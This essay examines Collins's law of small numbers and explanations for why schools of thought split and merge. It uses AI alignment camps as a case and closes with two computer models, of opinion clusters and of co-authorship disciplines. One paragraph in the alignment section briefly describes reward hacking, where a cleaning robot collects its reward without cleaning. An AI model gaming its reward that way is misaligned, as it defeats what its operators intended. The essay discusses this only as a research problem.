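# How schools of thought split and merge when attention is limited

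## Schools, attention and the camps of AI alignment

Sociologists have asked why some schools of thought split while others merge, and whether the number of rivals in a field decides which happens. They have studied this mainly through the history of philosophy, where records of who taught whom and who argued against whom go back some 2,500 years. The most ambitious answer comes from the American sociologist Randall Collins, who holds that a field has room for only a few lasting schools at once, that schools with strong support split to fill any free room, and that schools losing support unite or die out. Other explanations don't assume such a limit. AI alignment, a young field whose researchers split into camps within little more than a decade, offers a recent case for testing these explanations.

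### What makes a group a school

A *school* of thought is a group of thinkers who share a position, see themselves as a group and recruit successors. Agreement alone is not enough. Many mathematicians believe that numbers exist independently of anybody's mind, but most of them have never met, don't see themselves as a group and don't train anyone to defend the view.

Collins (2002), *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, opens with a passage from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called genuine schools "sociological realities" with leaders, followers, flags and battle cries. The article also gives a good example of how a school forms. George Herbert Mead, who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago, was little known outside a circle of local disciples. When he died in the middle of a lecture course, his teaching assistant, Herbert Blumer, took it over. Blumer turned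 Mead's following into a school by naming his ideas symbolic interactionism, attacking rival theories under that name, and making the ideas into a research programme for the next generation of sociologists.

Recruiting new members is the hard part of sustaining a school of thought. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sociology, Schools in*, even strong schools may weaken after one or two generations, because members quarrel over leadership or direction, or because the founding ideas seem to offer nothing more to research.

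### Places in a field, and what can happen to a school

Collins calls the shared audience of a field its *attention space*. Each discipline or specialty has its own, and its audience can follow only a few positions at a time. In the 1970s, the followers of Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people build up their everyday sense of reality, shared the attention space of American sociology with the symbolic interactionists, the school closest to their own. These two groups had the Garfinkel followers' bitterest fights. The symbolic interactionists found Garfinkel's claims absurd and also insisted that they had made them first.

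A *slot* is one of the few places in an attention space that a school can hold. Arthur Schopenhauer lectured in Berlin in 1820, just as Hegel was becoming the city's leading philosopher. Collins thinks Schopenhauer failed because the German Idealists, who held that the world is at bottom mind or idea, already filled every slot. A slot opened for him in the 1850s and 1860s, after opinion had turned against Hegel. Because Collins infers from Schopenhauer's failure that the slots were full, the case illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it.

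A school's *material base* is the posts, money and institutions that let its members work and teach. In the Greek world after Alexander, the Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans each had an organisation that owned property, and the income supported their teaching for centuries. Collins thinks this support affects ideas only indirectly. It determines how many people can make a living by arguing, and those people then develop their positions in opposition to one another.

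A school *splits* when it becomes two or more schools that recruit separately and argue with each other. Collins's standard case is the Idealists, who led the reform that created the modern research university in Germany around 1800 and then divided into the rival followings of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. A quarrel between colleagues is not a split if both sides still send their students to the same teachers.

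A *merger* is the reverse, in which two or more schools become one in doctrine or in recruitment. Collins's example comes from medieval India, where, as he tells it, Buddhist thinkers who were losing their monastic universities combined older rival positions into one synthesis, which reached its high point with Dharmakirti. In a *coalition* the schools stay separate, as the six orthodox Hindu schools did while maintaining a stable set of alliances. The difference is easy to miss from outside because allies often publish and campaign together, but in a coalition students still have to choose between the schools.

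*Extinction* is the end of a school that recruits no successors. The Epicureans taught for more than five centuries, but by the end of antiquity no one was left to carry on the school. It counts as extinct even though some of their writing survived and readers have admired it ever since.

### The law of small numbers

Collins, born in 1941, is an emeritus professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a former president of the American Sociological Association. He is a conflict theorist, who explains social order largely by struggles between groups, and has written on violence, educational credentials and intellectuals. His main work on schools, *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), charts the teachers, pupils and rivals of about 2,700 philosophers in Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world and Europe.

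He drew the *law of small numbers* from these charts. In a field where people are producing new ideas, about three to six schools at a time last more than one or two generations. A single school has no opponent to argue against, so creativity stops. When there are more than six, some fail to find successors and disappear in the next generation. The law is unrelated to the statistical fallacy of the same name, which is expecting a small sample to mirror its population.

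*Intellectual Networks*, an essay on the book, calls the precision of Collins's numbers "daring, and possibly unjustifiable". Collins is less exact in the 2002 article, where eminent thinkers appear at least in pairs, typically as three or more distinct positions, and rarely as many as six. For splits and mergers, it matters more that the number of positions has a low ceiling than whether that ceiling is five or seven.

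A more serious uncertainty is which fields the law covers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took Collins's theory to cover all intellectual disciplines. In the article, Collins affirms the law for philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities, but does not address how far the natural sciences have reached consensus. He describes modern natural science as "rapid-discovery science", in which researchers quickly settle the last controversy and build on the result. The law may or may not apply to a field that mixes philosophical argument with laboratory work.

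His unit of time is the generation of about 33 years, roughly the span of a thinker's productive life. He argues that decades and centuries are accidents of the calendar. By this count, readers of the book in 1998 were living five generations after Hegel and ten after Descartes. The law concerns schools that outlast one or two generations, so a dozen groups forming within ten years would not contradict it, and neither would the collapse of most of them ten years later.

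### AI alignment and its three camps

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. In one common usage, an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, illustrates the difficulty with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. A machine that earns a point for a full cauldron and loses nothing for a wet floor has a reason to do the same, since each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. The hard part is writing down, or teaching the machine,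 everything else that Mickey cares about.

MIRI was founded in 2000, so the field has not yet lasted one generation by Collins's measure. *Camp* is therefore a safer word than *school* for the groups within it. Their members share positions and know one another as allies or opponents, but it is too early to tell whether any camp can outlive its founders.

**Prosaic alignment** is work on aligning AI systems built with today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for new insight into intelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano introduced the word in November 2016. By "prosaic" AI he meant a system that could replicate human behaviour even though its builders had learned nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of such a system and argued that this was reason enough to start working on alignment, because alignment proposals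 depended little on the engineering details still unknown.

Some months earlier, Christiano had co-written an early paper in this spirit, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It sets out five research problems concerning accidents in machine-learning systems, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The first two are side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, and reward hacking, as when the robot finds a way to collect its reward without cleaning anything. The other three are how to supervise a system when checking its every action is impractical, how to let it try new things safely, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training.

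Most prosaic work now happens inside AI companies, whose staff adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, puts the number of people doing this at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". The figure is rough because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The techniques they list include constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, which both train a model to follow values or rules written in ordinary language.

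**Agent foundations**, the main form of theoretical alignment work, is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents and goals are. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists bounded rationality (how to decide well with limited time and computing power) and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world it is part of) as example topics. MIRI has long been the home of this camp, and its researchers have tended to think that safe AI requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone now has. Paul Christiano expects systems resembling current ones to be easier to align than MIRI does, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

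The problem of *tiling agents* is an example of this work. In this problem, an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor in general, the agent must prove, for every statement P, that if the successor can prove P, then P is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents this when the successor reasons in the same system as the agent. It shows that a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A system that proved this sentence for every P would therefore prove every P, including false ones. The agent can approve successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, but not successors as strong as itself, so each successor would be weaker than the last. Theorists want to know what kind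 of reasoning could let an agent trust an equally strong successor.

**Interpretability** tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse coding* is one way to separate them. Researchers take a list of activations x and look for an approximation

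x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

in which each d is a fixed direction, each f is zero or a positive number giving the strength of that direction on the present input, and n is much larger than the length of x. They choose the directions and strengths so as to make this sum small over a great many inputs:

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor approximation, the second penalises using many directions at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, only a few f's are nonzero on any one input, and a person who reads the texts on which a given f is large can say what its direction stands for, such as a city or an error in computer code. The formula does not guarantee that the directions will make sense to a reader, so this has to be checked by reading those texts.

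The Arb Research survey lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding and 10 on agent foundations. Both lists are selective, and the number of pieces is a poor measure of people or money, but the gap gives some idea of how unequal the camps' output is. The camps are also less distinct than their three definitions suggest. The compilers concede that their own interpretability category "isn't very conceptually clean", and some of the work in it uses simple tools for looking inside a model to solve immediate safety problems, which prosaic researchers also try to solve.

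### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why schools split and merge. Collins's is limited attention: an audience can follow only a few positions, so well-supported schools split to fill the free slots, while poorly supported ones unite or die out. A second is that people want to belong to a group but also to stand out, so they leave when it grows too large to set them apart. A third treats schools as clusters of people who work together, which split when collaboration within them breaks down and merge when collaboration between them grows. The fourth treats schools as rival bets on how to solve a problem, which last as long as researchers disagree about which line of work will succeed.

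## Limited attention: strong schools split and weak schools unite

Collins argues that intellectuals pay less attention to a thinker who merely settles a question than to one who gives others something new to argue about. A school therefore needs opponents as well as followers, and it has to win notice from an audience that can follow only a few quarrels at once. He derives a minimum and a maximum number of schools from this, then adds a claim about money and posts to explain which schools split and which unite.

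### Why a lively field has rival schools

The minimum of three schools follows from how arguments grow. Someone claims that a problem deserves attention and proposes a solution. If people take the proposal seriously, somebody else can make a name by rejecting it. *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All* (2007), by a blogger reading Collins's book, says the argument almost always draws in a third party who rejects both sides. *The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), by the same blogger, adds that this third position tends to attract people who pose paradoxes or treat every view as relative, and who often promote a distinctive way of life. Scepticism is the clearest example. Schroeder's review of *The Sociology of Philosophies* points out that scepticism has appeared repeatedly in the history of philosophy, but can't arise without fuller doctrines to oppose.

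Two positions are enough for a dispute, and a third usually follows, so Collins sometimes gives the minimum as a pair of eminent thinkers and sometimes as three schools.

The minimum is partly true by definition. Collins defines creativity as opposition to what already exists, so a field with a single school cannot be creative, whatever its members write. He accepts that one school has sometimes dominated a field, but he classes those periods as stagnant. His claim is therefore only that creative fields have rival schools, and testing it requires a measure of creativity that doesn't count rivals. He has one for individual thinkers, whom he ranks by how many pages histories of philosophy give them, and he maintains that every generation has at least two of the first rank. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed that Collins sometimes has to be generous to reach that number. Among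 the early Greeks, he has to count Anaximander, of whose writing a single sentence survives.

### Why surplus schools die out

Schools beyond the maximum die out because they fail to recruit students. Intellectuals who know their field well produce more good ideas than there are slots, so some people with good ideas and good connections go unnoticed. According to Collins, those who win attention gain confidence and work prodigiously because they can see that their next argument will matter to somebody. Those who go unnoticed lose energy, come to see their own work as less important, and attract few serious students. Their lineage may last for their lifetime, but it ends when nobody in the next generation takes it up.

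Young intellectuals must eventually decide whether to compete for one of the few visible positions, follow someone who holds one, or leave. A school that nobody attacks has little to offer a follower, because its problems are not the ones other people are discussing.

Alliances narrow the field further. Contenders need allies to attack their rivals effectively, and they give up some of their differences when they form alliances. Collins points out that even a habitual faultfinder does this, because dismissing a colleague's idea as a repetition of what X has already said gives X some credit. So a disagreement that could keep dividing without end settles into a few well-known schools. On Schroeder's reading of the upper limit, only a few positions can stay visible from one generation to the next, and they do so by making alliances.

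Under this mechanism, the losing ideas need not be worse. Collins says a field could just as well have built on the work of its secondary figures as on somebody else's, and he thinks this is why they are so bitter. He offers Karl Marx as an example. In the 1840s Marx belonged to the Young Hegelians, a radical circle in Berlin, and in 1846 he harshly criticized several members who had published their systems before he did. He then wrote in obscurity until the Paris Commune of 1871 made him famous. During those years he was harshest toward Mikhail Bakunin and Wilhelm Weitling, revolutionaries who in Collins's view held the slot that Marx's project was meant to fill. The example fits, but Marx also disagreed with both men about how to make a revolution, so it is hard to tell how much of his hostility came from rivalry over a slot.

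### How changes in support reach ideas

Collins explains in two steps why some schools have room to grow and others decline. First, political and economic change strengthens or ruins the institutions that give intellectuals a living, such as monasteries, universities, courts, research academies and the book market. Then the intellectuals rearrange themselves to fill the available slots, dividing if their institutions are growing and uniting if those institutions are failing.

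The end of medieval scholasticism, the philosophy of the universities, illustrates both steps. By the late Middle Ages the scholastics had settled into three schools: the Thomists, who followed Thomas Aquinas, the Scotists, who followed John Duns Scotus, and the nominalists. Each came to control its own universities and kept the others out of the curriculum and professorships. They criticised one another acutely, but none gave way. Then princely courts began to support thinkers outside the universities, and new networks for circulating intellectual news connected these thinkers. First the humanists and then the people of the scientific revolution made their careers in these courts and networks. They saw the scholastic quarrels as archaic, and the word "dunce" comes from the name of Duns Scotus, who had once been known as the "subtle doctor".

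His arguments had not become any weaker. Collins generalises from cases like this that a school with secure support can survive any amount of criticism. He borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that a conceptual scheme can adjust at many points without losing its framework, and adds that well-supported schools tend to answer their critics by taking more extreme versions of their own positions. Like the four Hellenistic schools, a school with steady support therefore neither splits nor merges until the institutions that support it change.

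Marx and Engels went straight from institutions to ideas when they said that the ruling ideas belong to whoever controls the means of producing them. Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, explains why a step between the two is needed. Karl Mannheim, who helped found the sociology of knowledge, traced thought to the rival aspirations of social groups but never said clearly how those aspirations led to the thought. Lundberg also quotes the philosopher Lars Bergström, who observes that people in one university department, with much the same education and a similar social background, can hold diametrically opposed views, which is awkward for any such theory.

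A theory that derives beliefs directly from people's backgrounds cannot easily explain this department. Collins sees it as an ordinary case, because people who share teachers and topics are the ones who most need to differ. In the 1930s the logical positivists, who wanted philosophy to follow logic and science, and the existentialists, who began from lived experience, each considered the other's work a prime example of meaningless philosophy. Yet Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, and Martin Heidegger, the most famous existentialist, came from the same network, which went back to the philosopher Heinrich Rickert. Lundberg regards the attention space as a clear advance on Mannheim, though he prefers the version of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who called the step between background and belief the philosophical field.

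Separating the two steps also makes Collins's theory easier to test. Schroeder calls material resources a relatively minor part of the theory, which is right for the content of ideas, since that comes from opposition between schools. But the material base determines whether schools split or merge. Historians can find out how many posts or how much property a school had without knowing whether it later split, so they can measure this cause separately from its effect, which they cannot do with slots.

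### Why pupils of one teacher part

A growing base creates posts, but Collins traces the quarrels among the people who fill them to their careers. A famous teacher has many pupils, and most of the early competition is among people who start with the same ideas and know the same important people. A pupil who only repeats the teacher has no chance of independent recognition, because the teacher already holds that slot. To get a slot of their own, the ablest pupils have to work out positions that differ from the teacher's and from one another's.

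Suppose a teacher has ten able pupils in a field with three free slots. If all ten carry on the teacher's doctrine, they share one slot. Any pupil who develops a distinct position has some chance at a second slot, so several will try. At most three can succeed for long, and the others become followers of the teacher or of a successful rival, so one school can become as many as four. If the field has no free slots, the ten pupils have just as much reason to stand out, but fewer will succeed. More will settle for applying the doctrine to a special subject or writing commentaries on it. Collins's example of settling is the scholar who gives up trying to rival Michel Foucault and becomes an expert on him.

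He distinguishes this from a son's rebellion against his father. If rebellion came from the psychology of the young, pupils of obscure teachers would rebel as often as pupils of famous ones, but he finds that they seldom rebel. Pupils have much to gain from a break at the centre of a field and little at its edge, and ambition is highest when new positions are opening up. Pupils at the centre pick up their teachers' confidence and the habit of being in the middle of the debate, then use both against their teachers' ideas. Aristotle was in this position when he remarked that Plato was a great friend but truth a greater one. A pupil who can take over a dead teacher's place, as Blumer took over Mead's, doesn't need to break away.

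Many talented people at the centre of a field still lose out. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had a large following in Germany. In the early 1920s Nikolai Hartmann and Heidegger both held junior positions at Marburg and were seen as rising young men, while another phenomenologist, Max Scheler, was for a time better known than either. Heidegger won most of the fame. Collins claims only that Heidegger's position in the network made him a contender, not that anyone could have used it to pick him out beforehand.

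These splits tend to come just after a victory. While a new movement is fighting for posts and readers, its members have a common enemy and reason to play down their differences. Once they have won, they have the whole attention space to divide among themselves. The German Idealists split after they had reformed the universities. Jean-Paul Sartre's circle of existentialists moved to the centre of French intellectual life at the end of the Second World War, and soon Sartre, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Albert Camus were quarrelling bitterly. In Sung dynasty China the Neo-Confucians, who revived and reworked the teaching of Confucius, also split, even though their founders were two brothers, their uncle and a family neighbour.

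The French quarrel shows both the appeal and the weakness of this kind of explanation. Sartre and his friends said that they disagreed about politics. Collins says that politics was the ostensible reason, and that the underlying one was that each of them needed an independent reputation and new things to say. Both can be true, but his account is compatible with any reasons the parties give, so only a pattern across many quarrels could count against it. He is wrong if schools split as often before they win support as after, or if pupils of minor teachers break away as often as pupils of major ones. Even this test is hard to run fairly, because historians know far more about the pupils of famous teachers. Collins concedes, about a related hypothesis, that scholars rarely write biographies of the unsuccessful.

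### Why declining schools pool their doctrines

Collins finds that declining schools more often unite than fight among themselves over the last few posts, and that they sometimes produce their best philosophy in the process. Late Indian Buddhism is one of his cases, and two more are European. In late antiquity, as the Christian Church gained political support and built up its own schools, the rival schools of pagan philosophy came together in the system of Plotinus. In the early seventeenth century, when Descartes and other new thinkers were pushing the scholastics aside, the Spanish philosopher Francisco Suárez combined the doctrines of the Thomists and the Scotists, rivals for centuries, in a single theory of being.

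The career reasoning that explains splits also helps explain mergers. A Thomist who distinguished himself from the Scotists could hope for attention as long as an audience of scholastics cared about the difference. Once that audience had begun to read Descartes, the difference brought him very little attention. The distinction that now mattered was between scholastics and everyone else, which put Thomists and Scotists on the same side, so it made sense for them to combine the best arguments of both schools into one defence.

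Collins distinguishes *synthesis*, in which a thinker works rival doctrines into one new system, from *syncretism*, a looser blend. In later imperial China, some people taught the "unity of the three doctrines", the view that Taoists, Confucians and Buddhists were saying the same thing in different terms. Collins calls this harmony an alliance of the weak and the depoliticised. The government had confiscated the wealth of the great Buddhist monasteries in the ninth century, and the Confucians who mixed with the monks tended to be out of official favour. People could say that the three teachings agreed without resolving the contradictions between them. Since the three traditions remained separate, this kind of syncretism is closer to a coalition than to a merger.

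A synthesis of two doctrines does not necessarily merge their schools, because one thinker can combine the doctrines in a book while teachers of both go on recruiting their own pupils. Collins's examples are mostly the systems of single great thinkers, so they are better evidence that the ideas of declining schools combine than that their memberships do. A school's ideas can also outlive it. For example, Descartes carried Suárez's main work on his travels, and Leibniz took refinements from it.

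Not every synthesis comes from weakness. In the 1998 book, Collins also counts Aristotle and the Neo-Confucian Chu Hsi among the great synthesisers, and neither man was defending a dying institution. A synthesis is therefore poor evidence that its makers were losing support, and inferring their decline from it would be circular. A synthesis made under pressure can also last. In the Harvard biology department, the molecular biologist James Watson declared the traditional field biologists outdated and tried to reform the department accordingly. The field biologists responded by combining their knowledge into the new subdiscipline of ecology.

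### Two rules that can conflict

Collins's phrase "strong positions split, weak positions unite" blurs two separate rules in his account. Under the first, if a field has more schools than slots, the surplus schools fail to recruit, and if it has fewer, new ones can form. Under the second, a school whose base is growing tends to split, and a school whose base is shrinking tends to unite with others. Combining the two rules gives four situations.

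| | The field has free slots | The field is full |
|---|---|---|
| **The school's base is growing** | The school splits, and its branches take the free slots. | The rules conflict. The school has the pupils and posts to split, but a new branch can last only if some other school loses its slot. |
| **The school's base is shrinking** | The school tends to unite with others in decline, although there is room for it to stand alone. Slots may stay empty. | The school unites with others or dies out, and the number of schools falls. |

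Both rules predict that a growing school will split when its field has free slots. Both work against a shrinking school in a full field, which will either merge with another school or disappear. When a shrinking school has free slots around it, the rule about strength mostly determines the outcome, because free slots leave room for a separate school but don't provide salaries for its members. If decline goes far enough, a single orthodoxy may remain, which Collins would call stagnation.

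The conflict arises when a well-supported school grows in a field that is already full. It is mostly absent from Collins's historical cases, because the change that builds one school's base of support usually ruins another's. In the seventeenth century, the courts that supported the new philosophers drew attention away from the universities, so the scholastics' slots came free when the newcomers needed them. On this reading, the rising school splits into slots that the falling schools lose. If one of six schools divides into three while the other five weaken, two of those five have to unite with a neighbour or die before the number is back to six.

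It is harder to say what should happen when every school is growing at once. Universities expanded enormously after the Second World War, and the number of posts rose in nearly all fields. Schroeder reports that, according to Collins, the result in philosophy was extreme specialisation, a great increase in publications, and no central issue that held everybody's attention. The schools did not consolidate, and no branch had to drive out another. That may well be a correct description, but neither rule predicts it, and it lets Collins explain away any field that has too many schools. If eight of them are thriving, he can say that they no longer share one attention space. The rule about the number of schools has a definite meaning only if the observer draws the boundary of the field before counting.

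The table also shows that crowding by itself produces extinction, so it is misleading to sum up Collins as saying that crowded fields consolidate. The surplus schools find no successors and their lineages end, and nothing in the rule about number leads them to agree with other schools first. Mergers come from the rule about strength, and a school can lose its support even in an uncrowded field. If a field goes from eight schools to five in a generation, the count does not show whether the three schools died, merged into others, or did some of each. The evidence is in the pupils and the doctrines. After a merger, a single line of teachers trains the next generation, and its teaching contains recognisable parts of both earlier doctrines. After an extinction, the last pupils have gone elsewhere, and the doctrine survives, if at all, in libraries.

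### Why about six?

Collins explains the minimum number of schools better than the maximum. Any claim can attract an opponent and a critic of both, which makes three schools, but it is less clear why a field should stop at six. The blogger who welcomed the law as useful and testable called this one of the "least explained" points in the theory. Readers of the book also disagree on the maximum, which is "about six" in The New York Review of Books and six or seven, or at most eight, in *Science is a Small-Numbers Operation, After All*. In another review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Bober suggests that only so much creative variety in a field seems practically possible, but this hardly explains the limit.

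The guess in *The Law of Small Numbers* is better. People can keep only about that many positions in mind as rivals to their own, and they treat smaller sects beyond that number as variations on the main ones. This fits Collins's account of Schopenhauer, whose audience took his philosophy of the will for another variant of Fichte's. It also explains why the limit would apply to opposing schools while the number of researchers or publications can keep growing. But the guess doesn't explain why the limit would be six, and nobody in this discussion has measured how many positions philosophers can keep apart.

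The same habit of lumping small sects together also raises a doubt about the evidence, because later historians have limited attention too. If they fold minor schools into major ones to write a readable chapter, a field will look as though it had six schools even if its members at the time could tell a dozen apart. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books suspects, more specifically, that Collins took the number from the traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, which each name six classical schools. The reviewer says modern Western philosophy usually has no more than three, at least within one country or language. Britain in the 1920s and 1930s had idealists, realists and positivists.

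Collins has a partial reply. Three is within his range, so the British case does not break the law. His argument for a ceiling also rests more on succession than on how many schools exist at one time. He argues that whenever more than six were thriving, several failed to find successors, and a traditional list of six schools could not by itself produce that result. He has called his current formulations of the law primitive, allowed that the upper limit may differ in art, music and literature, and treated the explanation of such patterns as unfinished work.

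The reviewer's three schools are a bigger problem for the theory of splits than for the law itself. If the ceiling is six, British philosophy between the wars had three free slots, and well-supported schools should have been splitting to fill them. If it is three, the field was full, and a new branch had to displace an existing school. Collins's two rules therefore predict different things depending on the number of slots, and he offers no way to tell how many a field has except by counting the schools that last.

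A simpler explanation for a small number of long-lived schools needs no limit on attention. Suppose each school has a 75 percent chance of finding successors in each generation, however many rivals it has. Of ten schools, about four will be left after three generations (10 × 0.75³ ≈ 4.2), which is within Collins's range. The two explanations predict different results when the field starts out more crowded. At the same constant rate, twenty schools leave about eight survivors. Under a limit on attention, the chance of finding successors would drop while there were twenty schools and recover as the field thinned out, again leaving about six or fewer. Collins's finding that some schools disappear whenever the number rises fits both explanations, because more schools mean more failures even at a constant rate. His ceiling requires the share of schools that fail to rise with crowding.

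## Growth and collaboration: splits and mergers without a limit on attention

Schools could also split and merge if there were no limit on how many could exist. Two computer models produce both splits and mergers without such a limit, one from people's wish to stand out and the other from changes in who works with whom. Each model turns a familiar explanation of why schools divide into rules precise enough to check, though neither is about philosophers.

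### When a group is too large to stand out in

In *Individualization as driving force of clustering phenomena in humans*, Mäs, Flache and Helbing (2010) examine why opinions form clusters. If people move towards the views of those around them, and everybody is in touch with everybody else, a population should end up agreeing. Earlier modellers avoided this result by assuming that people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. That assumption produces separate clusters, but when Mäs and colleagues allowed a 1 percent chance that somebody outside the limit would still have an influence, everyone eventually ended up in one cluster.

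Adding random changes of opinion to the earlier model didn't help either. On an opinion scale 500 points wide, random changes with a standard deviation of 5 points left a single cluster that wandered along the scale. With a standard deviation of 18 points, there was one large cluster surrounded by loners, and with 20, the opinions were completely random.

The solution in the 2010 paper is to make the randomness depend on how many people agree. It draws on psychological research into the wish to be unique, and on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that some forces bind individuals to society while others detach them from it. Each simulated person, or agent, holds an opinion o between −250 and 250. The computer picks an agent i at random and changes its opinion by

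Δoᵢ = Σⱼ (oⱼ − oᵢ) wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + ξᵢ

where both sums run over all the other agents. The first part moves the agent to a weighted average of everyone else's opinions, with the weights

wᵢⱼ = e^(−|oⱼ − oᵢ| / A)

Like-minded agents therefore count for most, and the constant A sets how far influence reaches. The second part, ξᵢ, is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of

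θᵢ = s Σⱼ e^(−|oⱼ − oᵢ|)

This last sum includes agent i itself, so even an agent with a unique opinion has its opinion changed a little. The constant s sets how strongly agents wish to differ. If the random number would push an agent off the end of the scale, the computer sets that number to zero.

The third equation makes the standard deviation depend on group size. An agent who holds the same opinion as agent i adds 1 to the sum, one who differs by one point adds 0.37, and one who differs by three points adds 0.05. Ten agents who share one opinion therefore each have a standard deviation of 10s, and fifty each have 50s.

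Mäs and colleagues ran the model with 100 agents, who all began at the middle of the scale. With A at 2, they describe three typical outcomes. When s was 0.4, the agents stayed in one cluster with small differences of opinion. When s was 6, they scattered across the whole scale, the condition Durkheim called anomie. When s was 1.2, they formed several clusters that lasted a long time and kept mostly the same members. Occasionally two of these clusters merged, and the enlarged cluster later split. In one run, the merger happened at about iteration 5,500 and the split at about iteration 7,000.

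To find out how common the third outcome is, they tried 20 values of s and 20 values of A, with 100 runs for each combination, and counted the clusters after 250,000 iterations. A gap of more than five points between neighbouring opinions marked the start of a new cluster. They classed an average below 1.5 clusters as consensus and an average above 31 as no different from random scatter. Many combinations fell in between, so the clusters don't depend on a precise balance between s and A. The results were the same when the agents began with opinions spread evenly over the scale.

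The arithmetic explains why small clusters last and large ones break up. Take two clusters of ten agents each, four points apart, with A at 2. When the computer picks an agent, each of the nine others in its cluster has a weight of 1, and each of the ten in the other cluster has a weight of e^(−2), or 0.135. This shifts the agent's weighted average 10 × 4 × 0.135 / (9 + 10 × 0.135) ≈ 0.52 points towards the other cluster. If the clusters are ten points apart, the shift falls to about 0.07 points, so clusters attract each other noticeably only when they are already close.

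The random changes are much bigger than this. With s at 1.2, when ten agents agree exactly, the random part of each agent's move has a standard deviation of 12 points. They still stay together because only the relative weights matter. An agent that moves 12 points away from the other nine, with no other agents nearby, still has only those nine to average over, so its next move takes it all the way back. Since it is now alone, the random part of that move has a standard deviation of only 1.2. An agent that lands closer to a different cluster will usually join that one instead.

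Agents don't return to exactly the same spot, which spreads the cluster out and steadies it. If ten agents sit one point apart in a row, the standard deviation for those in the middle is about 2.6 points instead of 12, because small differences within the group are enough to satisfy their wish to differ. If fifty agents crowd into the same stretch, five at each point, the standard deviation is about 13. To bring it down to 2.6, the fifty would have to spread over a stretch more than five times as long. With A at 2, the weight halves every 1.4 points, so agents at opposite ends would hardly influence each other, and a few random moves in the middle could break the group in two.

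None of the three equations contains the number of clusters. An agent responds to how many others share its view, not to how many rival views there are, so the model limits the size of groups but not their number. Twice as many agents should form roughly twice as many clusters, at least until the clusters crowd each other on the scale. This follows from the equations but is untested, because Mäs and colleagues only ran populations of 100. With 100 agents, the model can produce anywhere from two to about thirty clusters, depending on s and A. That range includes Collins's three to six schools, but the model doesn't explain why the number would fall between three and six.

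Collins also expects growing schools to split, but he thinks they do so because their members see free slots to fill. In this model a group splits because it is large, whether or not anybody outside is paying attention, and those who leave are not trying to oppose anyone. Mergers happen by accident when two clusters drift together. The merged cluster can last if both were small, but it is more likely to break up if both were large. The paper does not compare these predictions with records of real groups, so the case for the model rests on its assumptions about individuals and on its ability to produce lasting clusters, which earlier models did not.

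### Disciplines as clusters of co-authors

Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, model only who writes with whom, not opinions. They first studied physicists who published in American Physical Society journals between 1913 and 2000, linking coauthors and treating each journal as a group. The links became more concentrated within groups when quantum mechanics emerged in the late 1920s. They became less concentrated in the years before the society launched *Physical Review E* in 1993, which Sun and colleagues attribute to collaboration across established areas.

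Their measure of concentration is *modularity*, which compares the ties inside groups with the number that chance would put there:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of papers that authors i and j have written together, sᵢ is the total of author i's ties, and m is the total of all ties in the network. The term sᵢsⱼ/2m is the average number of ties i and j would have if every author kept the same total but partners were chosen at random. The factor δ is 1 when the two authors belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is zero when all authors are in one group, and above zero when there are more ties inside the groups than expected by chance.

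The simulation starts with one author, one paper and one discipline, and adds a paper at every step. The computer picks the first author at random, and with a fixed probability this is a newcomer. It then chooses co-authors by moving from author to author along existing ties. If an author has written three papers with one colleague and one with another, the computer is three times as likely to move to the first colleague. The computer has a fixed chance of stopping at each move. The paper's main discipline is the one most of its authors share, and every author then becomes a member of it. If two computer scientists and a mathematician write a paper, it counts as computer science and the mathematician also becomes a computer scientist.

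From time to time the computer picks a discipline at random and tests whether it should split by dividing its co-authors into two clusters. If modularity is higher with the clusters separate than with the discipline undivided, the smaller cluster becomes a new discipline. To test for a merger, the computer picks two disciplines with at least one author in common and joins them if that raises modularity.

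Two groups of three authors illustrate the rule. Suppose that within each group every author has written one paper with each of the others, which gives three ties per group and six in all, and that there are k ties between the groups. By symmetry each group has half of all the ties in the network, and the formula reduces to

Q = 6/(6 + k) − 1/2

With one tie across, Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36, so the authors should form two disciplines. With six ties across, Q is zero, the same as if they formed a single group. With all nine, Q falls to −0.1. The two groups should therefore be one discipline when more than six ties connect them. Any two groups with equal totals should stay separate as long as more than half of the ties are inside the groups.

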